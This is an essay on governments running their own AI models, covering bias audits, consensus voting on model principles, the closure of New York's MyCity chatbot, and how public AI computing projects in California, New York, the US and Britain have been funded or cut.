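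In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which tells agencies to buy only language models that seek the truth and are ideologically neutral. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example of an ideology to keep out. Another president could choose a different example, so what counts as neutral would depend partly on who was in office.

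The order's demands on vendors are fairly mild. A vendor can meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results, without publishing the model's weights. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor broke its terms, the vendor has to pay for removing the model. The order covers only federal purchases, so it doesn't apply to a model that Boston runs for itself.

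A mayor's office with its own model could steer it more easily. It could add a sentence to the system prompt in a minute, and residents would see only the answers. The city could make this much harder by publishing the system prompt, the principles, and a dated record of every change. It could also copy the test that Waight and colleagues used on GPT-3.5. Staff would ask the model the same questions about city politics in English and Creole, translate the answers into one language, and have people from outside the government choose the answer more favorable to the mayor. If the model is equally favorable to the mayor in both languages, they should choose each language's answer about half the time. A second test could compare answers about the mayor with answers about the mayor's main opponent.

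### When residents disagree

Voting on principles raises the usual problems of voting. Group-aware consensus is stricter than a majority vote, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is not quite right to describe the collective constitution as "a kind of rule by the majority". The table shows how group-aware consensus would treat three invented statements in a city whose residents form groups of 700 and 300.

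| Statement about the city's chatbot | Group of 700 | Group of 300 | All residents | Consensus score | Above 0.723? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It should say which office to contact | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0.90 | Yes |
| It should use informal language | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.64 | No |
| It should suggest calling the police about noisy neighbours | 90% | 30% | 72% | 0.27 | No |

A majority vote would adopt all three statements. The consensus rule excludes the advice to call the police, which the smaller group dislikes, but it also excludes informal language, which 80% of each group wants. The consensus rule is a good way to find uncontroversial principles, but the developer or the model has to settle the contested questions. Huang and colleagues also left the model to resolve conflicts between the principles they adopted.

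The score also depends on how many groups the researchers find. A statement with 85% support in each of two groups scores 0.72, but one with the same support in each of five groups scores 0.44. A city using this method would need to set the number of groups and the cut-off before seeing the votes.

The rule protects only minorities large enough to show up as a group. Creole speakers are under 1% of greater Boston's population, so a representative sample of 1,002 would include about eight of them, and fewer if the survey were only in English. Their votes would be absorbed into one of the larger groups. Online surveys also tend to miss such people. In an earlier programme to test ways of consulting the public, OpenAI found that people recruited online could be more optimistic about AI than others, and that most teams had serious trouble reaching people with poor internet access. Volunteers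 can dominate an open vote, just as a few motivated voters can choose a utility board when turnout is low.

For a translation model, it makes sense to survey mainly the people who will use it, since other residents have a legitimate interest in the cost but little in the wording. For a general chatbot, the city could survey extra people from small groups, in their own languages, and report their answers separately. Some things should not go to a vote at all. Boston's law already gives Creole speakers a right to language access, whether or not 85% of everyone else agrees.

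The wording of the question also matters. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) showed 51 people two constitutions and asked which they would prefer personally and which they would choose to govern AI for the whole country. Someone might want a blunt chatbot for themselves and a more careful one for everybody. A city needs to know what residents would choose for everybody, but most customer feedback measures only what each person likes.

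The contested questions that remain are political, and an elected council is a reasonable place to settle them. For example, a council could decide in a public meeting whether a chatbot should suggest calling the police about noise. The council's ability to do this is a stronger reason for public ownership than a survey is, because a company has no equivalent procedure when its users are evenly divided.

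### Whether people would trust a city's model

Polls that directly compare a government-run model with a company-run one seem scarce. The nearest evidence is a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, in which 62% of American adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. One question was about regulating AI and the other about developing and using it, so the three-point gap doesn't show that people trust companies more.

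Cities may do better than these figures suggest, because Americans generally trust local government more than the federal government, and a city already holds school records and tax bills. But trust in city government doesn't reliably predict whether someone would type a private question into its chatbot. An immigrant who needs a letter translated might reasonably prefer Google, which knows less about their case, to a service whose logs belong to the government. Fear of those logs could keep away many of the people a Creole translator is meant to help, and the city could reduce it by deleting each translation as soon as the resident has read it.

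Before building anything, a city could ask residents which service they would choose for tasks such as finding a bus route, disputing a parking fine or asking about eviction. It should ask in Creole as well as English and check the answers against a small trial, because people often say they would use a public service but then keep using the app they already have.

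## Case reports: how government AI projects have been corrected, cut or closed

New York City ran a public chatbot for more than two years, but few people used it. In a city of more than eight million people, it received about 2,200 questions in July and August 2025. It also gave unlawful advice, and the city kept it online for 22 months after reporters showed this. A vendor owned the model, but a city that owned its model would also depend on reporters, auditors and voters to correct it.

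### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City's chatbot launched in autumn 2023 as part of MyCity, Mayor Eric Adams's plan to put all the city's services and benefits on one website. It ran on Microsoft's AI service and was meant to answer business owners' questions using more than 2,000 city web pages.

On 29 March 2024 The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, and the local newsroom THE CITY published their tests of the bot. It answered that employers could take a cut of workers' tips, that shops could refuse cash and that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. All three are illegal in New York, with rare exceptions for landlords. The bot also failed to give the correct minimum wage.

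Adams refused to take the chatbot down. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), the city instead labelled it "a beta product" and warned visitors not to treat its answers as legal or professional advice. When a reporter then asked the bot whether people could use it for professional business advice, it answered yes. Julia Stoyanovich, a professor at New York University, called the city's approach "reckless and irresponsible" (NYU Tandon's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*). The city later improved some answers and seemed to narrow the range of questions the bot would answer, but in March 2025 it extended the bot to general city services.

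The New York City Comptroller, an elected official who audits the other departments, examined MyCity next. The comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), published on 30 December, describes a bot that still gave different answers to the same question. Many of the people a city most needs to reach write nonstandard English, but the bot had nothing to offer someone who asked for "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old". It answered in detail when the auditors put the words in the usual order.

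The technology office told the auditors that the bot was right more than 95% of the time, but it had calculated this from a count of recorded prompts instead of all the questions people asked. Using all the questions, the auditors found that the bot gave accurate answers to between 84.8% and 92.7% of them in August 2025.

The auditors and the office also disagreed about user ratings. Of the 70 people who clicked a thumbs up or thumbs down that summer, 50 chose thumbs down. The auditors reported that 71% were dissatisfied, while the office divided by the total number of questions and reported about 2%. Neither figure is a good measure of satisfaction, because annoyed people are more likely to click and those who don't click aren't necessarily happy. A city lawyer could have written 200 questions with known answers in a week or two, and the office could have tested the bot on them every month.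 The auditors recommended structured testing. The office replied that it already did this, but the evidence it supplied was a one-page summary of a test from 2023.

Zohran Mamdani became mayor in January 2026 and faced a $12 billion budget gap. Late that month he called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and proposed cutting it. He put its cost at around half a million dollars, while The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) cites nearly $600,000 for building its foundations alone. The chatbot had been taken down by 4 February. If people used it at the summer 2025 rate throughout its 28 months, it received about 31,000 questions, and building its foundations cost nearly $20 per question.

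### Which checks worked

Public bodies are subject to several kinds of scrutiny that private companies can mostly avoid, and New York applied nearly all of them to the chatbot.

| Check | What it uncovered | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters testing the bot, March 2024 | Unlawful advice | Warnings, some better answers, and eventually the closure |
| City Council hearing, September 2024 | Heavy use of contractors | Nothing visible; the city widened the bot's scope six months later |
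| Public spending database | More than 50 MyCity contracts, but not the chatbot's cost | Nothing visible |
| Comptroller's audit, December 2025 | Inconsistent answers and inflated accuracy figures | The office rejected all seven recommendations |
| Election, November 2025 | Nothing new | The new mayor closed it |

Press reporting provided the evidence for closing the chatbot, and the election brought in a mayor with no reason to defend it. A member of Mamdani's transition team had read the reporting and suggested cutting the bot as a possible saving. Adams had dropped out of the race before the vote, so voters did not remove him over the chatbot. A re-elected mayor, or one with a budget surplus, might well have left it running.

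The audit was more thorough than the reporting but had less effect. The auditors could demand documents, but for six months the office failed to produce many of them. The auditors had no power to order changes, and they published two days before the mayor left office. An audit in the chatbot's first year would have been far more useful.

In testimony at the council hearing, the AI Now Institute (2024), a research group critical of the technology industry, counted contracts worth more than $10 million in the city's spending database but could not work out what Microsoft had charged. The comptroller later put MyCity's total cost at more than $100 million. Some of that money must have been spent after the hearing, but the database probably showed outsiders only a small part of the spending.

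Reporters seem not to have used records requests, which let anyone ask a public body for its documents, because they could find the errors by typing into a web page. Records requests matter more for contracts. CalMatters has published the University of California's earlier agreement with OpenAI, including the prices. A company's problems are harder to see. California's SB 53, the 2025 law on advanced AI models, exempts developers' reports of critical safety incidents from the state's public records act (LegiScan, *Bill Text*). A city that ran its own model would normally have to release its error log to anyone who asked, with personal details removed.

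But private companies are easier to sue. A Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay after its chatbot misled a customer about refunds. Shortly before the scandal, New York's small business commissioner mentioned that chatbot and said, "That can't happen to government." A New York shopkeeper fined for following the city's chatbot might have got nothing, since American courts rarely excuse people who relied on mistaken official advice. Similarly, Konisky and Teodoro found evidence that public polluters pay fewer fines than private ones.

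Owning the model would have made the errors easier to fix permanently, though it would not have exposed them any sooner. A city that hosts a model can keep one version, remove the randomness from its answers and rerun the same test after every change. Publishing the weights also lets outsiders check the model, which is how a competitor exposed Rio's within days.

MyCity also shows why such a city might never own anything. Adams had promised that city staff would build it, but the technology office had too few, so it hired about 50 vendors. It paid one of them $2.5 million for work that included detailed plans and cost estimates that the office could not show the auditors.

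### CalCompute, a law without money

Governments should close bad chatbots, but it is harder to justify cutting a public AI project's funding before anyone can judge the project. The best records concern publicly owned computers rather than models, because more governments have bought computers.

California's legislature has twice passed a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The first version was in SB 1047, a 2024 AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed (summarised in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*). The second is in SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. Under that law, a 14-member consortium would design a cluster that the public fully owns and hosts, preferably within the University of California. It would report by 1 January 2027 on the cluster's cost, possible funding sources, governance and who could use it.

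Under the final clause of the text, which Counsel Stack reproduces, the section takes effect only when the legislature appropriates money for it. Until then, the state has no duty to appoint the consortium or build anything.

Newsom's revised budget of 14 May 2026 left CalCompute out, although the state expected $16.8 billion more revenue over three years than it had forecast in January (California Budget Center, 2026). Federal cuts were also costing the state billions, and Brownstein (2026), a law firm's budget report, describes a general reluctance to start anything expensive. But CalCompute needed only enough money to pay for a plan, and the law gives the consortium's members only their expenses. In a total budget of $349.9 billion, either somebody decided that even this could wait, or nobody with influence asked for it.

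A month later Newsom announced the state's half-price deal with Anthropic. The two decisions may be unrelated.

CalCompute survived because volunteers took it over. A community group already working with the state's Government Operations Agency (GovOps) formed the consortium itself. "GovOps gave us their blessing and we moved forward," its director, Daniel Romo, told Fox-Sowell (2026) in *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace*. The consortium includes researchers from seven California universities and is mapping which public bodies have computers, which need them and how they could share. Its report is due on the date set in the law.

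The arrangement costs the state almost nothing, but the law reserved six of the 14 seats for people chosen by legislative leaders, three of them representing workers, and a group that forms itself does not have to follow that balance. Legislators who chose none of its members will also find its report easier to ignore.

### Paying for it with a surcharge

On 16 November 2026 the Government Operations Agency proposed a way to fund CalCompute that would not depend on the yearly budget. AI developers would pay independent organisations to check the safety of their models, and the state would add a surcharge to those fees.

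The fees would not bring in money soon, because SB 813, which the legislature passed in August, gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to certify the organisations that would collect them, according to The Next Web (2026). They might not raise much either. If ten developers each spent $5 million a year on verification and the state added 10%, it would raise $5 million a year. New York's newest public AI machine cost $40 million, and replacing one like it every four years would take $10 million a year, excluding staff and electricity.

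The surcharge has a precedent, since many state utility commissions rely on fees from the companies they regulate. It would also give CalCompute an income that a governor could not quietly leave out of the May budget revision. It would be hard to pass because AI companies would be paying for a laboratory that tests their own products. If the surcharge counts as a tax under California's constitution, it would also need a two-thirds vote in both houses.

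The source of the money would also shape what CalCompute does. The agency wants CalCompute to give independent researchers the computing power to test advanced models and look for security risks. SB 53's purpose is broader and includes widening access to computing for research that benefits the public. Romo supports the testing but calls it "such a small aspect of what we're talking about". A cluster that existed to audit OpenAI would be of little use to a city with a translation model.

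### Public computing that kept its money

New York, the federal government and Britain have each kept public AI computing going longer than California has, two of them after serious setbacks.

| Programme | Money | Setback | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empire AI, New York State | Over $500 million, up to $340 million of it from the state | None so far | Second machine running since August; permanent centre due by the end of 2027 |
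| National AI Research Resource, United States | $35 million over five years for its operations centre, plus partners' contributions | President Trump revoked the order that launched it; the pilot was due to end in January 2026 | Becoming permanent, but without a law of its own |
| AI Research Resource, Britain | £250 million for the first two machines; over £1 billion pledged since | A new government cancelled its planned expansion in 2024 | Both machines in use; expansion planned to 2030 |
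| National supercomputer, Edinburgh | Up to £750 million | The same government cancelled it in 2024 | Restored in 2025; under construction |

Governor Kathy Hochul proposed the Empire AI consortium in January 2024. A private donor, the Simons Foundation, paid for its first machine that year, so the consortium had a machine running before most of the state's money arrived. SUNY's *Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online* (2026) reports that the first machine supported more than 130 projects and that over 300 were waiting for the second. According to the Central New York Business Journal, up to $340 million of the consortium's backing is state capital funding, which pays for buildings and equipment. A government saves much less by cancelling a project after spending such money on a half-finished building.

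Empire AI has also spread its benefits well. It has ten member institutions, three of which were to contribute a combined $50 million when they joined (Mary Scott Nabers' *New York boosts AI research with $165M funding package* (2025)). The machines are in Buffalo, and local state legislators praised the second one in the governor's press release. A future governor who wanted to cut the project would have to fight Columbia, Cornell and western New York's politicians. This has not been tested, because Hochul has been governor since the project began.

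The National AI Research Resource lends computing time, data and models to American researchers. It began as a pilot in January 2024 under an order from President Biden, and continued after President Trump revoked the order. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation set up a permanent operations centre in San Diego. By then the pilot had served about 900 teams in all 50 states (Bruch 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*).

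The resource probably lasted because it cost little and had support in both parties. More than 25 companies and nonprofits take part, according to the NSF, including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, and Trump's AI plan gave it a role. The $35 million comes to $7 million a year, which pays for coordination and support rather than large computers. A bill to write the resource into law has sponsors from both parties, and a House committee has passed it (House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026)). Earlier attempts failed (FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*), and until a bill becomes law, a later administration could end the resource without asking Congress.

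The National Science Foundation kept the computers, but from April 2025 it cancelled grants that the administration considered too focused on diversity, including some on detecting deepfakes, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026). A city's model could likewise survive a change of government while the new government changes what people may do with it.

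Britain is the clearest test of how an election affects government AI projects. The Conservative government had promised a supercomputer in Edinburgh and a larger AI Research Resource, which gives researchers, companies and public bodies time on AI supercomputers. Labour won in July 2024 and shelved both plans within a month, saying the Conservatives had never set aside the money. The two parties argued about this for a long time (Salmon 2026, *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*). Labour kept the resource's first two machines, in Cambridge and Bristol, which were already funded.

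Labour then restored the Edinburgh machine in June 2025, less than a year after dropping it, and promised to make the AI resource 20 times larger by 2030. The building's frame was complete by September 2026, and EPCC, the university centre that will run the machine, expects to start the service in early 2028 (EPCC, *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build*, 2026). The government needed the computing for its own growth plans, and the university had a site ready. A small city project would be unlikely to get the same second chance.

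Britain has also hired outside consultants to evaluate the AI resource from its early months, so ministers will have a baseline to judge it against. New York's technology office had no comparable evaluation for its chatbot.

None of these programmes is accountable to residents in the way a city utility is. Their users are mostly researchers, who apply for time and get it free or through their university. That helps explain why the programmes have lasted, since a few hundred professors with projects in the queue complain more effectively than a few thousand people who once asked a chatbot a question.

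### Votes against data centres

Anyone who wants to host AI locally now faces voters who oppose data centres. On 3 November 2026 Americans voted against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, according to a CNBC count cited by Political Wire in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents worried about electricity bills, water and air pollution. California legislators were already considering bills to protect households from the cost of powering data centres, according to CBS News' *Inside a California data center as communities raise concerns about energy costs* (2026).

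Two city-owned servers with their cooling might draw 40 kilowatts, about as much as 30 homes, while a large commercial data centre draws 100 megawatts or more, about 2,500 times as much. The city could put the servers in a room it already has. A badly drafted measure could still apply to them if it covered any building that houses servers, so a city attorney should read the definition before the council buys anything.

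A state or regional cluster is more exposed because it needs its own building and a large power connection. Empire AI's permanent centre is going up on a university campus, where its waste heat will warm other buildings. That seems a good model, since the neighbours benefit directly. Where a town owns its electric utility, the council may also have to explain why its AI project won't raise everyone's bills.

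The votes also show that elections are good at checking things people can see or have to pay for. Voters turned out against buildings and bills, but no city seems to have held a vote on its chatbot.

### What paying customers protect

Closing its chatbot saved New York money at no cost to the city, whereas Chattanooga would lose revenue if it closed its fibre business, and its customers would notice that day. A utility also keeps its income in its own account, so it does not have to win a place in the budget every year. CalCompute depended on the annual budget and failed to win a place in it.

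A public model can't get the same protection by charging residents, because they have free chatbots on their phones, but it might by charging institutions. *Why some California colleges are creating their own AI data centers* (Echelman, 2026) reports that public universities already pay for ChatGPT by the user, so public bodies will pay for AI. The hypothetical installation shared by thirty cities would cost $2.3 million a year for 150,000 employees, so each city would need to pay about $1.30 a month for each of its employees.

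Those cities would have to commit to staying. If each signed for four years, the life of the servers, one new mayor looking for savings could not end the project for the other 29. Towns that buy electricity together make much longer commitments, which protected their lenders but made it hard for Vero Beach to leave. Four years is short enough to avoid most of that problem.

A model can also be tied to work that the city must do anyway. Suppose Boston's translation model drafts 2,000 pages a year that the city would otherwise pay people to translate. At 250 words a page and 20 cents a word, human translation would cost $100,000. If Creole speakers check the drafts for half that, closing the model would add $50,000 to the next budget. A councillor looking for cuts would have to justify spending more for the same translations.

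Publishing a model's weights gives it a protection that no utility has. A town loses its power plant when the council closes it, but if the council closes an AI project whose model is public, another city or a community group can keep running a copy, as volunteers continued with CalCompute when the state would not fund it.

A council should be careful about how much it protects an AI project's funding, because the same protection would have helped New York's chatbot. With a guaranteed income, the city's technology office could have kept the chatbot in beta indefinitely, and it told auditors it had no plans to move it out. Customers who can refuse to renew are a better safeguard than a guaranteed budget, since few agencies would have signed up for a second year of a chatbot that could not reliably state the minimum wage.
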